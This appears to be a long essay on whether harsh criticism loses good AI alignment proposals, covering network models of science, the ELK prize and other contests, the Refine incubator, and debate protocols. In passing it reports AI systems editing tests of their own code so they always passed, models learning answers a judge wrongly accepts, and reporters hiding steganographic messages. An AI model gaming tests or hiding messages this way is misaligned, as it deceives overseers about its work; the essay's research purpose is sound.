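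Now suppose deterrence keeps 20 of the 100 proposals private, including 1 of the 5 workable ones. With the same critics, an average of 1.6 workable proposals survive instead of 2, but the workable share of survivors stays at about 30%. Someone who judged the system by that share would see no loss. The share would rise to about 35% if none of the 20 private proposals were workable, and fall to 24% if 2 of them were.

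### How a community can abandon the better theory

People in a research community also react to one another's judgements, so a mistaken rejection can spread. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) uses a bag of marbles, either mostly red or mostly blue, to explain one way this can happen. Each person privately draws three marbles, then announces a guess about the majority colour after hearing all the earlier guesses.

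Suppose the first three people say "red" and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so the first and fourth draws together are either tied or favour red. The second announcement adds a little more support for red, so the fourth person reasonably says "red" too. Everyone afterwards reasons the same way, and nobody learns about the fourth person's blue marbles. A group can therefore settle on the wrong colour even though its combined draws pointed to the right one.

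According to Zollman, laboratory experiments largely confirm that groups waste information in this way, although some people stick to their own draw and so help those who come after them. On a forum, a reader who sees promise in a proposal might similarly defer to several dismissive comments. But commenters, unlike the people drawing marbles, can give their reasons, so a later reader can check the argument instead of counting how many people accepted it.

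Zollman's models, published in 2007 and 2010, are about evidence that people have to collect. They are agent-based models, which *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), an encyclopedia entry, describes as computer simulations of individual behaviour that show patterns across a whole community. For example, a group of doctors might have an old drug that they know works half the time. A new drug works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better.

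In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better. She then uses Bayes' rule to revise her belief from her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. She learns nothing about the new drug from results with the old one. If a run of unlucky results leads every doctor to go back to the old drug, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

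Zollman compared groups of doctors in which everyone sees everyone else's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor sees only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse drug, because one unlucky batch of results reached everybody at once. In a ring, some doctors never saw the bad batch and kept testing the new drug, and the others could return to it after seeing their later results. The ring preserves what Zollman called transient diversity, in which people pursue different options long enough to find out which is better and then converge on it.

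Stubbornness can also prevent early rejection. When Zollman gave the simulated scientists strong initial opinions, they didn't give up on a theory after a few bad results, and full communication did less harm. But scientists who were very stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree within the time allowed.

The history of peptic ulcers resembles the simulated failure. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The study used a stain that doesn't show the responsible species well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory about 30 years later and won a Nobel Prize for it. The researchers who abandoned the theory had responded sensibly to what looked like strong evidence, so Zollman locates the problem in the community rather than in their individual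 reasoning.

Unlike a drug trial, an objection to an alignment proposal can come from a critic who has never worked on the proposal, and the author can sometimes refute it the same day. But it can have a similar effect to a failed trial, because if everyone drops a proposal after a persuasive early objection, nobody does the work that might have answered it.

### How narrow the effect is

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. It found that limited communication helped only when learning was difficult, meaning that there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the two theories were almost equally good.

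Zollman had set the success rates at 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers and a better theory that succeeded 51% of the time, the ring was less than two percentage points more likely than the fully connected group to reach the right answer. At 52.5%, this advantage disappeared. Larger groups also gained less from the ring, since someone in them usually collected enough good data. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups chose the better theory in 99.12% of runs and rings did so in every run. But the rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected groups.

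Alignment research may satisfy some of the conditions for the effect. It has few researchers, hardly any data on the advanced systems that most concern them, and rival approaches that are hard to compare. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which model settings correspond to which real communities, and conclude that people should worry somewhat less about the effect in practice. In his 2025 review, Zollman accepts that the value of diversity depends critically on how hard the problem is, and notes that ways of preserving diversity tend to delay agreement and can leave a community polarised.

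Even where learning is difficult, restricting communication is an odd remedy because it withholds data from people who already have too little. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to have some researchers keep exploring theories that look less promising, or to require a minimum amount of evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. They also examined a related model in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. Rings did better than fully connected groups when researchers did this 5% of the time, but at 35% the fully connected groups did better, at least on hard problems.

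This suggests that open criticism does less damage to alignment research if a few people keep working on unpopular ideas anyway. Too few may volunteer, because they alone lose out if an idea fails, as it probably will, while everyone benefits if it succeeds. A funder could pay some of them to continue, without asking critics to hold back.

### Newer models

Later modellers have mostly confirmed that the effect depends on the assumptions. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) changed how Zollman's scientists interact and how they assess rival theories, and got very different results under different conditions. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared five influences on a community's accuracy, including its size, the strength of its members' prior beliefs and how densely it is connected.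 Sparse connections were only one way to prevent a community from settling on a bad theory too soon, and gains in accuracy often required a lot of resources. Based on earlier simulations, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) suggested dividing a community into semi-isolated groups, so that ideas have time to develop separately but good ones can still spread. A research team does something a little like this when it discusses a sketch internally before posting it publicly.

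The people in these models share results but don't criticize theories. Zollman's review describes an exception by Borg and colleagues, who simulated scientists exchanging arguments, including some that attack a theory. Whether communication helped depended partly on whether the scientists would share arguments against the theory they were pursuing. This supports the cooperative version of builder-breaker, where builders volunteer the weaknesses of their own plans.

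*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) simulates scientists who abandon parts of their theories because a colleague's theory looks better. Each scientist runs experiments on an artificial world and fits a small neural network to the results. Scientists whose theories fit the known data poorly are more likely to copy parts of theories that fit well. Because Louis and Dubova built the world, they could also measure how good each theory really was, which the simulated scientists could not see.

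Across 2,301 runs, communities with a stronger preference for copying successful-looking theories tended to have better theories in the bottom quarter (a correlation of 0.36) and worse ones in the top quarter (−0.57). Average quality hardly changed. Copying eliminated many poor theories, but it also made the theories more alike, so communities were less likely to find an excellent one. This happened even in communities that were good at recognising which of their theories were better. The top quarter of theories in those communities had a median error of about 88, compared with 68 in communities that did not favour successful-looking theories.

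If alignment needs one excellent proposal, a drop in the quality of the best proposals matters more than an improvement in the worst. If someone might rely on one of the worst proposals, eliminating those could matter more. Louis and Dubova also found that their simulated scientists overestimated their theories by more as the problem grew more complex, which is a reason to distrust quick judgements of promise in a field as difficult as alignment. But these scientists give up ideas by copying rivals, and they never receive an objection they could answer. The simulation therefore shows what can happen when people leave unpromising ideas quickly, but not how often criticism makes them do so.

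Critics may also have more influence when they announce a verdict on a theory than when they explain what would follow from it. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated 24 scientists choosing between the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and the theory that burning takes in oxygen. All 24 first saw evidence for phlogiston. The evidence then changed to favour oxygen, but only four could see it clearly.

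The other 20 became almost certain of the oxygen theory during the simulation only when the scientists told one another how strongly they favoured each theory. When the scientists shared only what each theory predicted, the 20 made slightly better predictions but changed theories even more slowly than with no communication. Sharing preferences helped here because the well-informed scientists were right. The same influence could presumably spread a well-known critic's mistake to people who have little evidence of their own. Hallgren and colleagues did not test whether keeping a theory that has fallen out of favour is useful, since both theories always remained available.

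### What nobody has measured for alignment

Nobody has measured r, f or h for alignment proposals, and counting rejections is not enough to determine them. In the invented example, critics reject about 93 of 100 proposals when they reject 60% of the workable ones, and about 91 when they reject only 10% of the workable ones. A moderator who knew only that critics reject more than nine proposals in ten could not tell these cases apart, although critics reject six times as many workable ideas in the first.

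To estimate f directly, someone would have to collect proposals that eventually worked and find out how critics received the early sketches, but alignment has few proposals that everyone agrees have worked. Studies of peer review can measure how accurately reviewers judge finished papers in other fields, though a rough alignment idea may be much easier to break.

The other quantities are just as uncertain. Nobody knows how many proposals researchers keep private because criticism deters them, or whether those proposals are better or worse than the ones made public. Estimates of the value of a working proposal, and of the chance that a hopeless one would pass later checks, depend on disputed views about how dangerous advanced AI will be. To apply the network models, researchers would need to know how many people keep working on an idea after prominent critics reject it, and how much the rival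 approaches differ in their real chances of success.

A funder could try to learn more by paying researchers to develop a random sample of rejected proposals, but the sample would have to be large. If each rejected proposal had a 3.2% chance of working, there would be about a 20% chance that none of 50 worked. If each had a 0.6% chance, the probability that none worked would be about 74%. Fifty failures would therefore be only modest evidence that critics had been right to reject the proposals so firmly, and developing 50 proposals would occupy a large part of a small field.

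## Contests and an incubator for alignment proposals

Contests come closest to providing such a sample. Organisers collect many proposals at once, judge them by a stated rule and publish the results, but they don't pay anyone to develop the ones they reject. The best documented contest is the prize ARC offered in early 2022 for ways to solve ELK, the problem of getting a model to report truthfully what it knows.

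### The rules of the ELK prize

Anyone could play the builder by sending the Alignment Research Center (ARC) a strategy for training an honest reporter. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy earned $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker "would need to specify something new" to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break. Promising ideas that ARC already knew could earn an amount in between, as could an entry that supplied a new counterexample or clarified the problem.

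ARC listed nine features of the situations that had defeated earlier strategies. For example, translating honestly between the model's picture of the world and a person's might take any amount of computation, and people might have no way to discover afterward that the AI had tampered with the camera. A strategy had to work even if all nine held at once, unless the entrant could argue that some were impossible or inconsistent with one another. ARC also explained the breaker's most general move, which was to assume that a model learns exactly what its training rewards. Entrants therefore knew most of the likely objections before they wrote anything.

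This was a strict standard, but the organisers tried to be welcoming. They invited questions, "no matter how 'dumb'", and offered to reply to rough outlines with short verdicts, from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify". If several people sent similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample that later entrants would also have to address. Someone who submitted the same idea a few weeks later could therefore get a different result.

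Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, explained in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, was concerned that good candidates were "selecting themselves out" because they overestimated how much experience they needed. This loss resembles deterrence, but it came from people's doubts about their qualifications, not necessarily from fear of criticism. Karnofsky assured readers that it was fine if their move in the game failed like the ones before it. He also warned that most people would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

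### How the entries did

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first gave four people retroactive prizes of $1,000 to $5,000 for earlier proposals. It then evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in a first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Karnofsky's entries would have earned another $15,000 if his seat on the board hadn't made him ineligible.

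The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its ELK prize. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, about one for every six proposals, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize.

ARC published a counterexample to every family of winning proposals. A proposal won if it forced the breaker to assume something extra about the world, even if the strategy didn't work. ARC warned that not winning a prize was not "a consistent signal about the value of a proposal", since many interesting entries failed because of a known counterexample. It also admitted to making fuzzy judgement calls and using slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct its mistakes.

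Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and the amount of overlap surprised ARC. Sixteen of the winning individuals or teams had proposed versions of the same idea. If harsh criticism had kept one of them quiet, ARC would still have received that idea from the others. Deterrence does less harm when many people think alike, although these entrants had all read the same report and might have converged less if they had started from different material. Two other winning approaches each came from a single person, and if either person had stayed quiet, ARC might not have received that approach at all.

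### Two winning strategies and how ARC broke them

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, noticed that a dishonest reporter's answers should sometimes jump. For example, a robber might steal the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera, with the screen showing the diamond still in place. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long each time after that. By the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video, so a person watching sees nothing wrong.

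Very little changes between the ninth robbery and the tenth, so the direct translator, which reports what the model knows, gives nearly the same answers about both. The human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, says the diamond is gone in the ninth and safe in the tenth. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little.

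It is difficult to measure how much the world has changed. The most straightforward method compares the predictor's internal activity in the two cases. ARC replied that a predictor might store its picture of the world as a set of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so two very similar internal states could describe very different worlds. The honest reporter's answers would then jump more than the dishonest one's, and the penalty would favour the dishonest reporter. Making the predictor's representation smoother might not help, because physical events can also diverge abruptly. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC had neither found nor seen a definition of continuity that solved this.

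Sixteen winners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers were useful to a second AI. For instance, the second AI might have to guess the predictor's internal activity from the reporter's answers. Honest answers should help because they convey information the predictor has, including things a person would miss.

ARC's first objection was that the reporter could hide a code in its wording. "The diamond is safe" and "Yes, it's still there" mean much the same to a person, but the choice between them can carry a message to the second AI. Hiding messages this way is called steganography. ARC believed such channels were essentially always available, and gave only honourable mentions to entries that this objection defeated.

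Other entrants blocked the simple code by limiting the reporter to a few possible answers or by requiring its answers to be consistent with one another. To break these versions, ARC had to imagine a reporter that hid its message in made-up facts that no observation could contradict, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Entrants could easily exclude questions about the moon, but ARC expected subtler cases to remain, especially where people couldn't rule out tampering. It called this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world" and awarded these entries prizes. The same basic idea could earn $1,000 or at least $5,000, depending on whether its author had repaired the first flaw, so someone who judged only the unrepaired version would have underrated it.

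ARC was less sure of some of its counterexamples. One group of winning proposals involved compressing the predictor's internal state, keeping enough information to answer questions but too little to work out what a person would believe. ARC described how a dishonest compressor could get around this, but said it was unclear whether any computer could feasibly do it. It also acknowledged that the proposal seemed to make a bad reporter's job harder. The proposal still failed the worst-case standard, but a developer looking for partial protection might want to keep it.

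### What entrants heard back

One entrant sent ARC two rough "stub" proposals and was told that existing counterexamples were broadly meant to cover them. The entrant posted both in the contest's public comments to find out why. The first was to reward the AI for using concepts that people can understand. Someone replied that the best predictor might be incomprehensible, so a developer who insisted on familiar concepts could lose out to one who didn't. The plan might still work in practice, they added, if the loss in performance was small and developers agreed to accept it, "but ARC isn't looking for a solution of that form".

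ARC objected that the plan might require more resources than the contest's rules allowed. Someone who heard only that ARC had turned it down could easily conclude that it was useless. Because the entrant asked in public, anyone else with the same idea could read the reason.

Public criticism and discussion can also produce proposals. David Dalrymple, who received a $5,000 retroactive prize, wrote in a comment on ARC's announcement of the first winners that he had suggested giving a quarter of it to Scott Viteri, and that he believed ARC had done so. Dalrymple estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without reading an earlier public comment by Viteri. He reasoned that half of the prize therefore depended on both of them, and proposed splitting that half equally, following a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. Viteri later won $10,000 for a proposal of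 his own.

Another commenter under the same announcement thanked ARC for the contest but had spent a lot of time on what looked like dead ends. They wondered whether that reflected on their suitability for alignment research, though the contest's rules were for judging strategies, not people.

The contest drew many entries despite its strict standard, but we can't tell whether the friendly tone helped. People may have entered for the money, the chance of a job or the well-explained problem. To separate these effects, ARC would have needed to run a similar contest with harsher replies or smaller prizes. The entrants also chose to send their ideas to people who had promised to try to break them, so they probably minded criticism less than those who stayed away. We therefore can't infer much from the number of entries about how many people a strict standard deters.

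### What other contests rewarded

An earlier competition had much looser requirements. In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev offered $5,000 of Christiano's money for any publicly posted work that advanced understanding of alignment. Entries didn't have to propose a solution or withstand a list of objections. The first round attracted over 40 entries. In *AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano raised the total prize money to $15,000 and divided it among six winners.

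Entries fell over the four rounds held between 2017 and 2019, from 40 to 37, 12 and then 10, according to LessWrong. Its account mentions a lack of prestige and the time the prize took to run. One participant suggested that the winning entries looked so polished that newcomers felt they couldn't compete. If that is right, seeing excellent work rewarded can discourage people even when nobody has criticised their own.

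In 2022, AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems: how to prevent or detect an AI that keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, and how to build an advanced AI that people can still shut down. It received 118 submissions and gave seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000. The organisers thought these problems were still too poorly defined for precise grading, so the results depended heavily on the judges. One commenter associated two of the judges with the view that only a scientific revolution could solve alignment, and wondered how less radical proposals would fare.

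In 2022, the effective altruism movement held a criticism and red-teaming contest, with prizes for finding flaws in its ideas and work. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, then invited essays that might change its views on AI and divided $225,000 among six entries. The EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* explains that judges looked for considerations that changed what they believed.

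Several winners disputed predictions of how AI could go wrong. Open Philanthropy gave a $50,000 first prize to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outrun its alignment. A second prize of $37,500 went to an essay arguing that deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to conceal other aims, is less than 1% likely by default. Both winners asked whether a feared outcome was likely, as Turner had wanted builders to do. A contest for critics can therefore protect proposals as well as eliminate them, if it also pays for criticism of the usual objections.

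Large payments don't guarantee good criticism. In a comment on OscarD (2026), *AI safety prizes*, a reader called Austin thought that Open Philanthropy's highly paid criticism prizes "weren't that good", and that a blog's book review contest had been much better at finding talent. OscarD argues that prizes work best where anyone can easily check a solution, and doubts that organisers can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail. Competition also gives people a reason to keep early results and failed attempts to themselves. OscarD suggests paying for partial results and "promising failures" if people share them. ARC did something similar in 2022 by paying for strategies it could still break.

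The newest contest from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies much less on argument. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asks for an algorithm that takes the weights of a randomly generated neural network and estimates its average output as accurately as possible within a limit on computation. ARC wrote that its earlier prizes had "either been more pedagogical or less central" to its research, and that it could now make progress on some core problems by improving a measurable score. The first main phase opened in June 2026 and brought the total prize pool to more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

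A plausible objection alone can't eliminate an entry in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest, because the entrant can submit the algorithm and see how it scores. ARC is betting that methods for random networks will eventually work on trained ones, but the score doesn't test this. ARC also awards smaller prizes at its discretion for the method that most improves understanding. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) invite entrants to include negative results in their write-ups. One entrant published 69 lines of research with the measurements that led them to abandon each one. Such a record lets other people check whether an idea was dropped for a good reason, which they can rarely do when someone gives up an idea after a discouraging conversation.

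Another contest, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), pays both sides of the builder-breaker game. Teams build lie detectors for language models that have been induced to lie, a task close to ELK. Red teams prepare the difficult test cases beforehand. *Request for Proposals, Red Team, Lie Detection Competition*, from Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs, offered each red team $10,000, up to $2,000 for computing and a further $15,000 if its data met agreed specifications. The red teams have to produce examples of models lying, so a detector can't be marked down for failures that nobody can create, but the contest also can't test for failures that only appear in more capable models.

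The largest recent call for alignment proposals, the Alignment Project, paid for work in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 and received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. Shortlisted applicants then worked with AISI to improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers judged the full proposals. The programme, which now has £27 million, funded 60 of them.

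AISI therefore rejected nearly nine in ten applicants before anyone helped them. About six in ten of those who got help succeeded. The help may have made a difference, but AISI had already picked the most promising applications to receive it. AISI could have learned how many good ideas the first cut was losing by also helping a random selection of the rejected applicants and sending their improved proposals to the same reviewers.

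### Refine, an incubator for unusual agendas

Conjecture, the company for which Shimi wrote his defence of productive mistakes, tried to protect new ideas while they were still forming. From August to October 2022, it hosted Refine, a paid three-month programme in London that aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas. Conjecture said that most feedback and mentoring in the field went to a few existing research directions. Refine would instead offer a little teaching and a lot of feedback on participants' own ideas, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund.

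Shimi reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that none of the five participants met that aim. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an agenda, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the last wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. All five would highly recommend the programme and thought it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

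Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end of Refine. He gave these compliments extra weight because of "the base negativity of the field", though he also mentioned negative feedback. This fits the earlier calculation about objections, since praise is more informative when it comes from people who criticise nearly everything. But some participants had worked in alignment before they arrived, so Refine doesn't account for all of their understanding.

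Shimi blamed the result mostly on how he had run the programme. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and in related chat groups, which brought in people with similar backgrounds and left little chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strongly for people who could generate their own ideas, cope with the strain of independent research, and learn from their mistakes.

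He also regretted not starting the programme with "poking as many holes as possible" in models of alignment, along with a broad tour of existing research and more explicit exercises. He expected this to give participants a detailed understanding sooner, which would make later feedback on their ideas more useful. He had set out to protect unusual ideas, but ended up wanting more adversarial critique at the beginning. Unlike in a hostile comment thread, participants would have attacked models of the problem before they had a proposal of their own to defend.

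Conjecture planned no further cohorts. Shimi had come to doubt that producing new researchers was the right goal, since it left somebody else to work out how to solve alignment. He also thought MATS, a larger programme, was doing a great job. A commenter pointed out that MATS pairs each participant with a mentor and puts less emphasis on wholly new agendas, so its growth might not replace what the incubator did.

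Someone else who had discussed Refine with Shimi thought he had judged it too harshly. This person expected new directions to be rare even in a well-run programme, saw variations on existing ones as the usual form of success, and thought three months was clearly too short. Refine's result of zero out of five fits that view as well as it fits Shimi's. Even if each participant had a one in ten chance of developing a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none about 59% of the time. Refine also had no comparison group of similar people who spent the same three months under ordinary criticism. Its result is therefore weak evidence against sheltering ideas, and Shimi's account of what he would change is probably more informative.

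### A poll and a call for neglected approaches

Many researchers share the worry that led to Refine. AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, polled about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents generally didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment, or that current work covered the range of plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability (studying what happens inside models) and tests of models' abilities and behaviour, and least enthusiastic about theoretical approaches.

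Harsh criticism may have caused the gaps in coverage, but the survey had no question about their cause. Researchers may also avoid unusual topics because funding is scarce or because they want a conventional career. Berg and colleagues suspected that people preferred interpretability and testing because these offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. They also found that respondents scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotion, and thought this might discourage bold work. That would make it more likely that criticism deters researchers, but nobody measured whether the more anxious respondents kept more ideas private.

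In another result, respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be, which suggests that researchers overestimate each other's pessimism. An author who does this may also expect a proposal to be received worse than it would be. If so, a mistaken belief deters some proposals, and moderators or senior researchers could correct it.

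AE Studio recruited almost all its respondents through a post on LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. People who had left the field because of criticism were unlikely to see the post. The company also had a stake in the answers because it was already pursuing neglected approaches, which it disclosed.

*Science advances one funeral at a time* later invited people with a "crazy hunch" to bring it to AE Studio. It lists scientists whose colleagues dismissed them before they turned out to be right, including Barbara McClintock, who discovered that genes can move between chromosomes. One commenter replied that many of the scientists in these stories had changed their minds when they saw enough evidence. Another compared scepticism to an immune system, which must sometimes overreact if it is doing its job. In this commenter's experience, most of the exciting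 claims that experts dismissed had been false, such as the report of neutrinos travelling faster than light. The commenter suggested looking for standards that better separate promising ideas from hype, rather than lowering the existing ones.

AE Studio responds by testing many ideas quickly. It accepts that each neglected approach may have only a small chance of mattering, but expects that trying enough of them will make a success much more likely. The size of the increase depends on each idea's chance of working. If 50 independent ideas each had a 2% chance, at least one would work about 64% of the time, but if each had a 0.2% chance, that would fall to about 10%. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* puts the whole effort at about 15 full-time staff, so even a programme designed to try unpopular ideas has to decline most of them.

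## Alignment proposals that were criticised early, and what became of them

Contest results can't show what happens to a criticised idea over several years, because a contest ends when the organisers name the winners. Training on human feedback, AI safety via debate and ELK all met serious objections early, but researchers worked on them for long enough afterwards to show how each developed. A simpler plan for ELK, which relied only on rewarding correct answers, is the best-documented case of a proposal that critics were probably right to drop.

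### Training on human feedback

Christiano applied the worst-case standard and ruled out training on human ratings, because an AI that understood the world better than its raters might earn high ratings by deceiving them. He used the objection to decide what to research next. *My research methodology* describes a family of methods, including iterated amplification and debate, in which AI assistants would point out consequences that a human rater would miss. Developers kept using human feedback, and some also replaced the human rater with a second model, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

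Researchers have since observed milder versions of the predicted failure. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that raters tend to reward sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), bragging and misleading the user by mistake. They also cite evidence that human feedback can train a model to give convincing but wrong answers. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe AI systems that edited the tests for their own code so that the tests always passed. Some systems that learned to cheat this way later acted dishonestly and harmfully in unrelated settings. Their reward came from automatic tests instead of people, but they exploited a similar weakness.

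Kenton and colleagues also trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems while a weaker model, which could solve about two thirds of such problems itself, judged the solutions. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to track the model's accuracy. The share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model was learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted.

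None of these examples involves an AI that secretly gains influence and then fakes what its overseers see, which is the catastrophic part of Christiano's story. He had said this might take a long time to happen. The method's wide use shows that it is valuable for models whose work people can mostly check, but doesn't prove that it is safe under the worst-case standard, which also covers systems that people can't check. A model that flatters its users is also only weak evidence that a later one will deceive them on a large scale.

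### AI safety via debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue about a question in short statements. A person then decides which agent was more truthful and useful, and the winner gets the reward.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the change, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. They argue about smaller and smaller parts of the program until they disagree only about which version of a software library the live system uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

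The 2018 paper also gave a mathematical argument that debate could lead a judge with limited time to the right answer, even on some problems the judge would need exponential time to solve alone. The argument assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

#### The obfuscated-arguments objection

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described tests in which people acted as both debaters and judges. The tests exposed several dishonest tactics, and the researchers found remedies for most of them. One tactic was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy for AI debaters was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement, so that the opponent could ask the copy what it meant.

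Early proposals for AI debate had no remedy for obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can make a long argument in which a few steps are false but neither side knows which ones. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

Suppose the question is whether a very large number has any prime factors other than itself. A quick mathematical test shows that it does, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says there are none and supports this with two claims, that there are no factors below some value X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which. If the judge asks for more detail on one of them, the dishonest debater can divide that range in two and repeat the trick.

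Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to distrust this argument. But as far as they could tell, a debater could construct less obvious ones for every physics question they had been studying. The debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After doing this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer. A judge can't simply reject long, complicated arguments, because honest debaters often need them too.

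Others had raised the theoretical problem several years earlier, and the tests added evidence that human debaters could often exploit it. Barnes and Christiano then stopped hoping that debate could verify every conclusion supported by steps a person can follow, however long the argument. They now expected it to work only for arguments that were short enough to search or could withstand a few errors.

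Christiano described another way debate could fail. While learning to predict videos, an AI might also learn to predict things no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer, through a process too complex for debaters to break into pieces. A developer would then have to rely on predictions it couldn't check or fall behind competitors. The report that introduced ELK also concluded that debate seemed insufficient in the worst case. In a LessWrong post, *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, one reader found it hard to see why falling behind competitors would matter in the report's example of guarding a diamond, but guessed that the concern was about the real world.

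#### How the objection shaped later versions

One response, published in 2024, required the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. This leaves no hidden steps, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's short calculation may become far too long to write out once every step has to be clear to a person.

The 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues keeps the debate short by changing who has to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The next round continues with that claim, and a human judges the final one. The prover earns a reward only by correctly saying in which direction the estimator is wrong.

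Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Under the earlier rules, the honest side lost if it couldn't find the flaw, but here a dishonest prover gains little from a flaw that neither side can find.

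The new rules make an honest prover's task harder, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on every claim. The prover therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to small errors in its parts. If each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number.

For example, suppose two thirds of studies say that a drug works. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ = 4. In a proof with 50 steps that must all be correct, one mistake ruins the conclusion, so ρ = 50.

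An honest estimator can still defeat unstable false arguments on average. But the protocol also rejects a correct answer if the prover has only an unstable argument for it, an error Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to allow for safety. The prover must also be able to answer the smaller claims correctly, and each round can contain only a few of them because the estimator's work increases steeply with their number.

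The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected it. They then worked with Brown-Cohen on the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which gives a guarantee for each question instead of an average over many.

In that protocol, one AI, Alice, divides her claim into parts. The other, Bob, either challenges one part or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her. If most of the papers actually disagree with her, she must have misdescribed at least about a quarter of those 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by challenging one at random. If she says that only 50 support her, a single false claim could change the result, so Bob can object that her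 argument is too sensitive to errors.

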